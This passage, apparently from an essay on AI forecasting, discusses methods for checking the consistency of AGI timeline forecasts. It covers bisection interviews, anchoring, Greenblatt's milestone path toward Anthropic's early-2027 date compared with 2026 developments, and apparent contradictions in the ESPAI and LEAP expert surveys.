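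A change of definition helps only if it changes the time between the milestone and the end state. If Nadia adds a reliability requirement that delays both by five years, the wait between them is still 16 years. If her end state already included the requirement, only the robot's date moves, to 2039, and the wait falls to 11 years. The interviewer should write down the new definition and ask for all the dates again. Otherwise Nadia could use a strict definition for one question and a loose one for the next, and her answers would never look odd.

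In public arguments, listeners often can't tell whether a forecaster has changed a date or was describing a different milestone. Commenters on *The case for AGI by 2030* disagreed about whether two dated forecasts by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conflicted or referred to different capabilities. Some milestones are too vague for a new definition to help much. A commenter on *Broad timelines* expected people to disagree for years about whether AI had reached the point where it "could take over from humanity".

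### Four questions for fifteen milestones

Suppose an interviewer has 15 milestones in order of difficulty and wants to know how many of them a person expects by the end of 2035. There are 16 possible answers, from none to all 15. Each yes-or-no question can halve the possibilities, so four questions are enough:

- Will AI reach the 8th milestone by then? Yes.
- The 12th? No.
- The 10th? Yes.
- The 11th? No.

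The person apparently expects ten milestones by 2035, but the interviewer has asked about only four milestones and assumed that the other answers follow the order. The person might believe that the 3rd milestone will take until 2040 and that the 14th will arrive in 2030. The search can't test for this kind of inconsistency, because every possible series of answers to its four questions fits some position in the list.

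Asking for dates, as Nadia's interviewer did, is a little better because it can expose a conflict. If Nadia had given 2033 for computer jobs and 2032 for the harder milestone of wiring a house, her dates would have conflicted with her own ranking. But the interviewer could only have caught conflicts among the few milestones that came up.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for lists of numbers, asking how many entries you must check to tell whether a long list is in order. According to *Testing local properties of arrays* (2018), the standard test roughly imitates a binary search, which finds an entry by repeatedly halving the list. For milestones, the interviewer picks one of the 15 at random, say the 11th. A search for it would pass through the 8th, the 12th and the 10th. The interviewer asks for all four dates and checks that the 8th and 10th are no later than the 11th,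 and the 12th no earlier. If at least three of the 15 dates would have to change to put the list in order, each random pick has at least a one in five chance of exposing a conflict.

The number of questions this test needs grows slowly, by a fixed amount each time the list of milestones doubles in length. *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (2018) explains that no test can avoid this growth. The test would save a lot of time on a list of hundreds of milestones, but with 15 the interviewer may as well ask for every date.

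People also make mistakes when answering, and extra questions make these easier to notice. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) analyses a game in which one player looks for a number with yes-or-no questions and the other may lie once. Its main result shows that seven questions are enough to find one of 16 positions despite one false answer, compared with four when every answer is true. The three extra questions protect against one careless reply, but only if the person has a definite position in the list.

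A consistency test therefore needs questions that would be redundant if the person were consistent. The interviewer can return to milestones that the search skipped and ask about them in shuffled order, so that the person can't just make each date a little later than the last. The interviewer can also ask both for the date of a milestone and for the milestones expected by a date. Nadia gave 2031 for computer jobs, so if the interviewer later asks what she expects AI to be able to do by the end of 2031, computer jobs should be on her list. Leaving some time between the two questions makes her less likely to repeat what she remembers, but after several weeks she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

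### Finding a midpoint without a scale

Nadia's sixteen years look odd partly because she placed wiring a house seven-eighths of the way to the end state. There is no agreed scale of difficulty for checking that placement. If she had placed it a third of the way along, the same two dates would imply a steady pace, with eight years for the first third of the difficulty and sixteen for the other two-thirds.

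In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson used a method that relies even more heavily on such a scale. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, he asked AI experts how much progress the field had made towards human-level capabilities over the previous 20 years, and extrapolated their answers to timelines of a century or longer. If an expert thought AI had covered a tenth of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace. Someone who doubted either the fraction or the steady pace had little reason to accept the resulting date.

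Bisection doesn't need an agreed scale because it tests people against their own judgements, such as the midpoints Nadia chose. If she now says that wiring a house is only a third of the way, then a month-long software project, which she considered easier, can't be halfway, and she has to revise her earlier answers too. If she won't estimate difficulty at all, the interviewer can still put her milestones in order and ask what happens during the longest wait. That shows what she expects to take the most time, but not whether the pace is strange.

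For software, task length is a rough scale for finding a midpoint. For example, 128 hours is midway between 8 and 2,048 because it is four doublings from each. The t-AGI scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* could serve the same purpose for cognitive work in general. But tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. A commenter on the post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that AI does well on some very long tasks mainly because they are easy to split up and delegate. The commenter expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to a large team of people who knew little about the project. A 128-hour task could therefore be much closer to one end of the path than the other, depending on which task the interviewer has in mind.

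### Anchoring and steering

Sarma and colleagues list anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys, and bisection may be especially prone to it because each question builds on the previous answer. After saying 2028, Nadia may have chosen 2031 and 2034 by adding a few years each time. The long wait at the end would then come from the order of the questions. If the interviewer had started at 2050 and worked backwards, Nadia might have answered 2046 and 2042, putting the long wait near the beginning.

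Something like this may have happened in the 2016 ESPAI, where the combined forecast was 44 years for HLMI and 121 years for automating every occupation. Respondents who were asked about every occupation had already estimated when five individual occupations would be automated. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people tried to be consistent by making each date sufficiently later than the one before, which pushed the final date far into the future. Yudkowsky thought the gap showed that respondents couldn't estimate the answer but had a sense of which one was socially desirable. The survey varied the wording and the preceding questions together, so the gap alone can't show which explanation is right.

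*Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) recommends asking an expert for a lower and an upper bound before anything else, and suggests that this may weaken anchoring because nobody can start from two numbers at once. Bisection may offer some of the same protection, since the person always has a date on either side of the one they are choosing. A more direct way to check for anchoring is to question half the participants from today forwards and half from the end state backwards. If the position of the long wait depends on the starting point, anchoring probably caused it.

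The interviewer can also steer the result by choosing the midpoints. An interviewer who wants to shorten Nadia's timeline can ask about software and benchmarks, where she expects rapid progress, and leave her to defend a long wait at the end. One who wants to lengthen it can ask about looking after small children or repairing old plumbing. The choice of which half to split also matters, and Nadia's interviewer always chose the later half, so was likely to find any delay there. Some fairly long wait is to be expected anyway, because if someone divides 24 years into four steps, at least one must last six years or more.

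Several precautions make steering harder. The person can choose the midpoints, as Nadia did, or the interviewer can fix a list in advance and publish it with the answers. Two interviewers with opposite views can question the same person separately. Interviewers can also use the method on people with early end dates as well as late ones. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a conversation with a researcher who gave roughly a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, the questioner describes often asking people who are confident that AGI is near to spell out their reasoning step by step. An interviewer using bisection would ask someone who expects AI to do every human job by the end of 2029 what it will be able to do by the middle of 2028. If they say that robots will still struggle with wiring then, that leaves 18 months for robots to master electricians'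 work, surgery and every other physical job. They too could argue that AI will speed up research, but they would have to explain how machines could be designed, tested and shown to work so quickly.

### Yudkowsky's question and other forerunners

Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the "least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that also appear in Metaculus's definition of weakly general AI. The best recent result on these was between 50% and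 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%.

Like someone bisecting time, Yudkowsky fixed a year and asked about capabilities, but he asked for the limit of what people thought possible rather than what they expected. His question also covered a period short enough for everyone to see the result. He argued that anyone able to say what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to name things that will be impossible in two, and concluded from the panelists' silence that their confidence didn't come from any model of progress.

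The argument has some force, but the silence didn't expose a contradiction. Someone who is sure that AGI won't arrive within ten years must also be sure that it won't arrive within two, and could have given AGI itself as an answer. They needn't know which lesser feats are out of reach, because their confidence might come from the field's long record of missed predictions, which is little help in judging a specific task like the dishwasher one. The panelists also had reason to hesitate in public, since Yudkowsky notes that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was present and they knew his company might go and do whatever they named. Yudkowsky also doesn't report asking people who thought AGI was near, who might have found the question just as hard. One reader proposed adding a question like this to surveys of machine learning researchers, which would allow that comparison.

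Kokotajlo's question from 2021 is closer to bisection. He asked people who thought AGI was at least 20 years away what the next ten years would look like, and expected them to predict a lot of exciting progress but nothing transformative. One person compared the coming decade or two to the rise of internet companies, with AI products everywhere, sluggish economic growth and people still going to work. Kokotajlo largely agreed with this picture of everyday life, but expected it to last only "up until it's too late", and he gave a 25% chance that nanobots would be taking large parts of the Earth apart by 2030. They described nearly the same economy despite their different timelines. To find the disagreement, he would have needed to ask about capabilities that might change before the economy did, such as how much of AI research AI could do.

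As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of bisecting a timeline, whether under that name or as binary search, interpolation or backcasting (working backwards from an assumed future). The method has no clear inventor. The best-established similar method may be Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously, receive feedback and answer again. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI, conducted between 2014 and 2024. But Delphi aims at consensus in a group, so its record provides little evidence about whether bisection finds tensions in one person's beliefs.

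A trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to bisection or to a fixed list of the same number of milestones, then count the tensions each method found and the forecasters accepted as real. They could also vary which end the questioning starts from to measure anchoring, and use interviewers with different timelines to measure steering. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the people who revised a date still believed the new one.

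## Working backward from a published date: Anthropic and early 2027

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set out intermediate milestones leading to Anthropic's published end date of early 2027. Most were for 2026, so they can now be compared with what happened.

### What Anthropic predicted

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the US government its recommendations for a national AI plan. Its blog post about them said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The recommendations said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. The blog post credited the forecast to an essay by Dario Amodei, but Amodei had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In September 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company still expected powerful AI around early 2027.

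"We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%.

He also had to make the milestone more precise. Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such an AI could do virtually all of the following without people:

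- AI research and development, at least about as fast as people would do it
- the remote work of any one company or laboratory in most scientific fields
- the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would count the prediction as false if AI obviously couldn't do these things by the start of July 2027. He expected the automation of AI research to be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

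The only earlier predictions Greenblatt could find were Amodei's about code. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt judged that the 90% prediction had failed. He also thought it a poor milestone, because Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of only 20% to 40% while AI was probably writing most of the code they committed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, two months after Amodei's twelve-month window ended.

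### How Greenblatt filled in the path

Greenblatt took his milestones from the *AI 2027* scenario. He thought powerful AI was very unlikely to arrive by early 2027 unless AI greatly sped up AI research, as it does there, and he understood Anthropic's expectations to be similar. He then adjusted the scenario's dates:

1. He placed powerful AI halfway between two of the scenario's milestones, a superhuman AI researcher and a superhuman remote worker. In *AI 2027*, that point falls in September 2027.
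2. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, and so level with its June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario to go.
3. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, those 27 months had to fit into 17. The path therefore takes 17/27, or roughly 60%, of the scenario's time.
4. The scenario has a superhuman coder six months before powerful AI. Shortened, this becomes about three and a half months, which puts it in December 2026.
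5. He filled in the months before that by judgement, assuming that progress would gradually speed up.

The table shows the result beside his own forecasts. A speed-up of 3 means AI is as valuable to a company as having its research engineers do everything, including meetings, three times as fast.

| Date | Speed-up of engineers on the path to powerful AI | What AI can do on that path | Greenblatt's own forecast |
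|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Starting point | Slightly lower speed-up |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Most engineering tasks that take a day | Speed-up below 1.75 |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Most that take two weeks | Speed-up below 1.75 |
| September 2026 | 5 | Most that take many months | Speed-up below 1.75 |
| December 2026 | – | All research engineering | Speed-up of 1.75, and most tasks of nearly a day |
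| February 2027 | – | All AI research | – |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI | 6% chance by early 2027 |

Going from one-day tasks in March to two-week tasks in June is a tenfold increase, which means doubling about every 27 days. That is much faster than Greenblatt had expected in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), where he had METR's time horizons doubling about every 170 days.

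### Why he gave it 6%

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than on this path, so that December 2026 would look much like what this path projected for March 2026. His main reason was METR's trend, which implied a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026. He guessed that horizons for ordinary engineering work inside an AI company were about half as long, because METR's tasks are easier to check.

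He also expected delays after AI had mastered engineering. A system that matches decent professionals often takes more than a year to beat all of them, and the last missing skills may be the hardest to train. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might speed up by only about 70%. He thought the step from automated engineering to powerful AI could take one to four years. So even if the December 2026 milestone was met on time, he thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027.

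A breakthrough could disrupt the trend, but he thought breakthroughs of that size came about once a decade. He had more sympathy for the objection that the trend itself was a weak guide. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, and now it was fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might be enough to make it fully capable. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

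### March 2026

The path's March milestones arrived nearly on time, at least at Anthropic. In a poll that month of 130 people on its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a new model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. His own guess in April was 1.75x for research engineering and 1.55x for technical work overall. That is close to the path's 1.8x for March and is the level he had forecast for December.

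Task lengths also fit. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview, the most its tasks could then measure. Halving these, as Greenblatt did, gives about six hours and at least eight, or roughly a working day.

OpenAI's records look much worse for the path. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates from November of how often agents finished research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they succeeded 13% of the time in March and 35% in October. By this measure, they still had not reached the March milestone by October. The gap is too large to ignore, even though OpenAI may have been behind Anthropic and its figures cover research tasks as well as engineering.

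### June and September 2026

Greenblatt's projection almost certainly placed the June milestone of two-week tasks too early. Anthropic wrote that month that, if the trend held, AI could manage tasks lasting days in 2026 and weeks in 2027. The company's own extrapolation was therefore at least half a year behind what Greenblatt had projected for it.

In Greenblatt's example for June, AI usually succeeds at writing efficient, production-ready software to run a large model on an unfamiliar chip. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents succeeded 25% of the time at writing this general kind of code, for running and serving models, and 79% of the time at monitoring training runs.

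Greenblatt had pictured September's AI as more or less able to do the job of a junior research engineer. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". Although the job titles are similar, OpenAI's standard is lower. Its intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while the AI Greenblatt pictured usually completes tasks that would take many months. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successes of OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

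The September speed-up of 5 is harder to assess. Kokotajlo's estimate for engineers at AI companies in August was only 2. But in October METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, and a simple model that Greenblatt had published in April connects the two kinds of speed-up. If AI makes a company's staff L times as fast and its computing power grows as usual, then

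pace of AI progress = 1/3 + (2/3) × L^0.55

A third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The exponent is below 1 because research also needs computing power for experiments. In this model, doubling the pace requires an L of about 5.3, close to the path's figure for September. However, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to an L of about 2 to 12.

The model is also disputed. Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's version to require a speed-up of about 8 for the same doubling, and Anthropic had claimed that the doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift the company was then observing. And AI may not have caused all of the faster progress. Grendel1209 argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's report is evidence against a doubling due to AI, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. OpenAI researchers'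 use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

### A late milestone that came early

One milestone on the path arrived long before its suggested date. Greenblatt had suggested that by October or November 2026, AI would usually complete huge software projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting the Rust compiler. By March, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt describes running AI on two large projects of his own. It did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code quality was low.

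He had expected horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's, and now thought they were about 20 times as long. AI can write its own tests for this kind of project and keep fixing what fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. Little AI research work is this easy to check, which helps explain why engineers were not yet five times as fast. Real progress didn't follow the scenario's order of milestones.

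### December 2026 and after

Research engineering still needs people in early December 2026. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI said in November that humans remained central to AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project's median dates for the Automated Coder, a similar milestone, were all late 2027 or later.

The dates for automated AI research and powerful AI have not yet passed, but meeting them would require far faster progress than the rest of the path has had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the real pace at roughly 65% of that in *AI 2027*, based on the scenario's predictions for 2025. Greenblatt's path needs about 160%. The final dates might still be wrong by months rather than years, since the AI Futures Project wrote in November that it expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027.

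Greenblatt's own forecast was too slow in some respects. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. During 2025, Greenblatt cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, then raised it to a little under 30% in early 2026.

### What a missed milestone refutes

Anthropic never endorsed the milestones in the table. They depend on Greenblatt's reading of "powerful AI", on the shape of someone else's scenario, and on his assumption that progress would be fairly smooth. If events in 2026 don't match the milestones, the error may be in any of these rather than in Anthropic's date.

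Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 50% chance by early 2027, with 25% from steady progress and 25% from a sudden breakthrough late in the period. If missed milestones in 2026 rule out the steady path but provide no evidence about the breakthrough, the forecast should fall considerably, to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.50), or about 33%, but powerful AI by early 2027 would still be possible.

Anthropic would have trouble using this defence. In its recommendations, it based the date on "current research trajectories", and in June 2026 it argued that most AI progress is incremental, with major new ideas arriving years apart. It was therefore fair to read its view as one of smooth progress. But actual progress was less smooth. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview, and quotes Anthropic's statement that its researchers had made the advances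 behind it without significant help from AI. A forecast in which AI drives the acceleration would not have included such a jump.

Like bisecting time, this method follows one possible future, so it avoids subtracting one median date from another. Greenblatt's forecasts show how much this can matter. His median date for AI that contributes more to AI research than people do is about 3.5 years before his median date for AI that beats top experts at remote work generally. But if the first milestone arrives before 2035, his median wait for the second is only about 1.75 years.

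It also turned a forecast for early 2027 into claims that people could check within months. A reader could improve on it by drawing several paths, including one with a late breakthrough, and noting which milestones they all share.

### What should change each side's mind

In November 2025, Greenblatt described how he would respond to different versions of 2026, and how he thought Anthropic should.

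| What 2026 looks like | Greenblatt's timelines | What Anthropic should do, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the path through June | Much shorter | Become somewhat more confident |
| Slower than the path but faster than his forecast | Shorter | Probably lengthen its timelines |
| Matches his forecast | Slightly longer | Admit the error and rely more on trends |
| Slower than his forecast | Longer | Lengthen its timelines even more |

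Even if progress had kept to the path through June, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to only about 15%. Progress that year was closest to the case that was slower than the path but faster than his forecast, and he did shorten his timelines.

He also said that measuring how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies could change both sides' forecasts. If he came to believe that Anthropic's staff really were four times as fast, his median for the Automated Coder would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years. He guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if the true figure were much lower than they thought. Both sides would have to measure the same thing, though. Doing last week's tasks four times as fast is worth less than doing all work four times as fast, because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise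 have skipped.

Anthropic has been less specific about what would change its mind. *When AI builds itself* considers the possibility that progress stalls, and responds that every capability Anthropic can measure has followed the same curve without bending. A bend would presumably count as evidence against Anthropic's view, but the document doesn't specify how large the bend would have to be, or by when it would have to appear. The document also doesn't repeat the early-2027 date, and its timeline gives "20XX?" for the stage at which Claude could build its successors.

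Clark has since put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 30% by the end of 2027 and above 60% by the end of 2028. If powerful AI includes the ability to fully automate AI research, as Greenblatt's definition does, Clark can't consistently give powerful AI more than about a 30% chance by early 2027. Either he has become less optimistic since September 2025, or he has a harder milestone in mind than Greenblatt does.

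## Contradictions found in surveys and panels

Jack Clark made both of the forecasts that seem to conflict, so someone could ask him to explain them. Published survey results are harder to check this way because they usually give one combined figure for each milestone, and two such figures may conflict even if each respondent's own forecasts are consistent.

### The 69-year gap in ESPAI

The combined forecast in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. Machines that can do every task in a surgeon's working day can do a surgeon's job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues found that the FAOL date was later than the HLMI date in every round of the survey, by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

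No individual gave both dates, because ESPAI randomly assigned each person one of the two questions. Adamczewski lists the raw answers from the two groups.

| Question | HLMI, median answer | FAOL, median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

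The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) appears whether respondents are given years and asked for probabilities or given probabilities and asked for years, so the question format can't be the cause. The median date for a 10% chance of FAOL is 20 years later than the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI.

The groups were large and randomly assigned, so chance can't explain the gap either. The average probability of HLMI by 2047 is 50%, while the average for FAOL by the same year is below 20%. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the FAOL average doesn't reach 20% until 2051.

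If the survey had asked everyone both questions and got the same averages, a consistent person would have given FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI, so only people who contradicted themselves could have pushed the HLMI average above the FAOL average. Each of them could have given answers at most 100 percentage points apart. An average difference of more than 30 points would therefore mean that more than 30% of respondents contradicted themselves.

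That calculation assumes that people understood both definitions as written. It also can't identify which people would contradict themselves, and people shown both questions together might have noticed the conflict and changed an answer. But it does show that either a large share of AI researchers would give incompatible answers when asked separately about tasks and jobs, or many of them took the two questions to be about different things.

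### What respondents may have had in mind

The gap also appears for individual, well-known occupations, so it doesn't depend on a few obscure jobs that machines might master last. The FAOL group also forecast when machines could do the jobs of AI researcher and surgeon, and both 50% dates fall after the HLMI date but before the FAOL date. Together, the forecasts imply that machines will do every task better than people before they can do either of these jobs.

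One of the survey's narrower tasks suggests a reason. The task was to conduct a machine learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference, with no human input after a one-sentence description. Respondents expected AI to do this before HLMI, although it is a large part of an AI researcher's work. They may have taken a task to be something short and well specified, and a job to include everything else, such as deciding which study to run and dealing with colleagues. If so, they treated HLMI as a lower bar than intended.

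The answers to a further question are evidence against another possible explanation, that people pictured only mental work when they read "task" but included physical work when they read "occupation". The survey asked the FAOL group to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Science came next with 77, ahead of healthcare with 56 and management with 49. If physical work had been the main obstacle, more people would presumably have named plumbers or electricians.

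Cost doesn't explain much either, because both definitions require machines to be cheaper than human workers. The FAOL definition requires only that such machines "could be built", which if anything makes it easier to satisfy. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction to consider feasibility and answered about adoption instead. If so, they expect employers to keep hiring people for decades after machines could do the same work better and for less money.

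Respondents in the HLMI group were told to assume no major disruption to science. This could make the two averages compatible, but only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. If HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 without a disruption, and FAOL has less than a 20% chance by then overall, the chance of avoiding a disruption until 2047 must be below 40%. Respondents were not asked for that probability, but it would be surprising if AI researchers typically put the chance of a major disruption above 60%.

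### Naming jobs and support theory

The jobs that the FAOL group dated first may also have affected their answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a possible reason in their support theory, published in 1994. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that A brings to mind, the judged probability of A rather than B is

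s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the specific ways something could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind than describing it in general terms. FAOL fails to arrive by 2047 if even one job is left. People who have just thought about surgeons, AI researchers and an especially difficult job of their own choosing already have several jobs in mind that might be left, so FAOL by 2047 seems less likely to them.

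The effect is in the right direction, but it would have to be very large. If the support on each side is equal, the judged probability is 50%. To lower it to 20%, the support for "some job is left" would have to quadruple, which is a lot to expect from five examples. ESPAI can't show whether the examples had this effect, because everyone who answered the FAOL question had first estimated dates for the jobs. A future round could test this by leaving out the jobs for a random half of the group.

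The best-supported explanation for the gap is that people may associate the word "task" with a low bar. The list of jobs may also have contributed. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

The FAOL answers are also much less stable. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI and an average of one year for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds. Such a large change in 14 months suggests that people did not have a settled view of FAOL.

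### Adamczewski's pooled date of 2073

Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combined the answers. Because fewer people answered about FAOL, he resampled their responses so that each wording had equal weight. He then took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. In the combined forecast, machines have a 20% chance of being able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

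He mainly argues that readers will remember a single date whatever the researchers publish, and that they have mostly remembered the earlier one. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results, he found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, omitting the survey's FAOL date of 2116, and one gave both.

Pooling corrects that imbalance but doesn't resolve the contradiction. If respondents had different end states in mind, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events. Otherwise, at least one wording biased their answers, and averaging keeps half of the error. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence in using the median, a choice that greatly affects the numbers.

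The median can also hide how divided people are. For the years 2080 and 2100, the FAOL probabilities form one cluster near zero and another near 100%, with few in between. Adamczewski therefore recommends publishing the range of opinion too. The middle half of his pooled answers for 2048 runs from 1% to 60%. He concedes that part of this range comes from the wording, and that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

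### The slowdown in LEAP's time-horizon forecasts

In its eighth wave, LEAP asked the same panel what the longest METR 80% time horizon of any model would be by the end of 2026, and when a model would reach eight hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030.

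Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings. The panelists allowed a little over eight months for this, or about seven months per doubling. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes another 1.23 doublings. They allowed 36 months for this if "2030" means the start of that year and 48 if it means the end, or 29 to 39 months per doubling. The table gives the same calculation for the other two groups.

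| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Months per doubling in 2026 | Year of the eight-hour horizon | Months per doubling after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 | 2030 | 29–39 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 | 2028 | 10–20 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 | 2037 | 85–93 |

The three groups almost agree about 2026 but then differ by up to nine years. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2026 were close to the historical trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) puts the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months for 50% horizons, and METR reports a very similar trend at 80%. If the pace the experts forecast for 2026 had continued, the eight-hour horizon would have arrived around September 2027.

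These answers are in tension, but they don't contradict each other, since progress could slow down. Combining different people's answers doesn't fully explain the apparent slowdown. At least half of the experts gave 3.4 hours or more for the end of 2026. If each expert had expected a steady pace of their own, those experts' forecasts would all have reached eight hours by about September 2027, and the median date would have been no later than that. Since the median was 2030, some experts must have expected progress to slow, or answered the two questions without comparing them. We can't tell from the medians how many did each.

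Someone who expected a slowdown could have had good reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. They may also have doubted that METR could measure such a long horizon, because an eight-hour horizon at 80% success would probably mean a 50% horizon beyond the 16-hour limit of its tasks. Fithian's finding about unequal steps in difficulty is a weaker reason to expect a slowdown. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost steadily with each doubling of task length, so the step from 3.4 to eight hours shouldn't be unusually hard.

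### What METR measured afterwards

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its results. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so nearly all the progress the experts expected by December had already happened. Panelists who answered before that day were starting from 1.5 hours, while later ones could start from 3.1 hours. The published medians combine both groups' answers.

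Mythos Preview was still the newest model on METR's list of time horizons in August. The evidence since Mythos Preview suggests that AI has comfortably passed 3.4 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. In September, METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that are easy to check. Newsroom America reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues showed continued exponential gains in some capabilities, though the update used a larger set of tasks.

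Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a much higher figure of 26.7 hours for the best model at the start of September, extrapolated from an index of AI capabilities rather than measured. Naam thinks such figures badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work was only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. An expert thinking of that kind of work might sensibly have given a late date, but LEAP asked about METR's benchmark. On that benchmark, AI may well have reached eight hours already, years before the experts' median date.

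The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is as large as the whole increase the experts expected in 2026. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

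### Robin Hanson's question

Answers to Hanson's question about the previous 20 years of progress conflict with the dates experts gave in other surveys. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, reports that most subfields had apparently covered only 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level AI in those 20 years, with little sign of speeding up. At a steady pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years, whereas experts asked directly for a date typically said 30 or 40 years.

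Grace lists nine possible explanations. Some would mean that only the totals conflict. Hanson spoke to few people, who may have worked in slow subfields or been hard to impress. He asked his question in conversation, and the answers matched his own views, so he may have prompted people to be modest or to agree with him. The people willing to estimate past progress may also differ from those willing to name a date.

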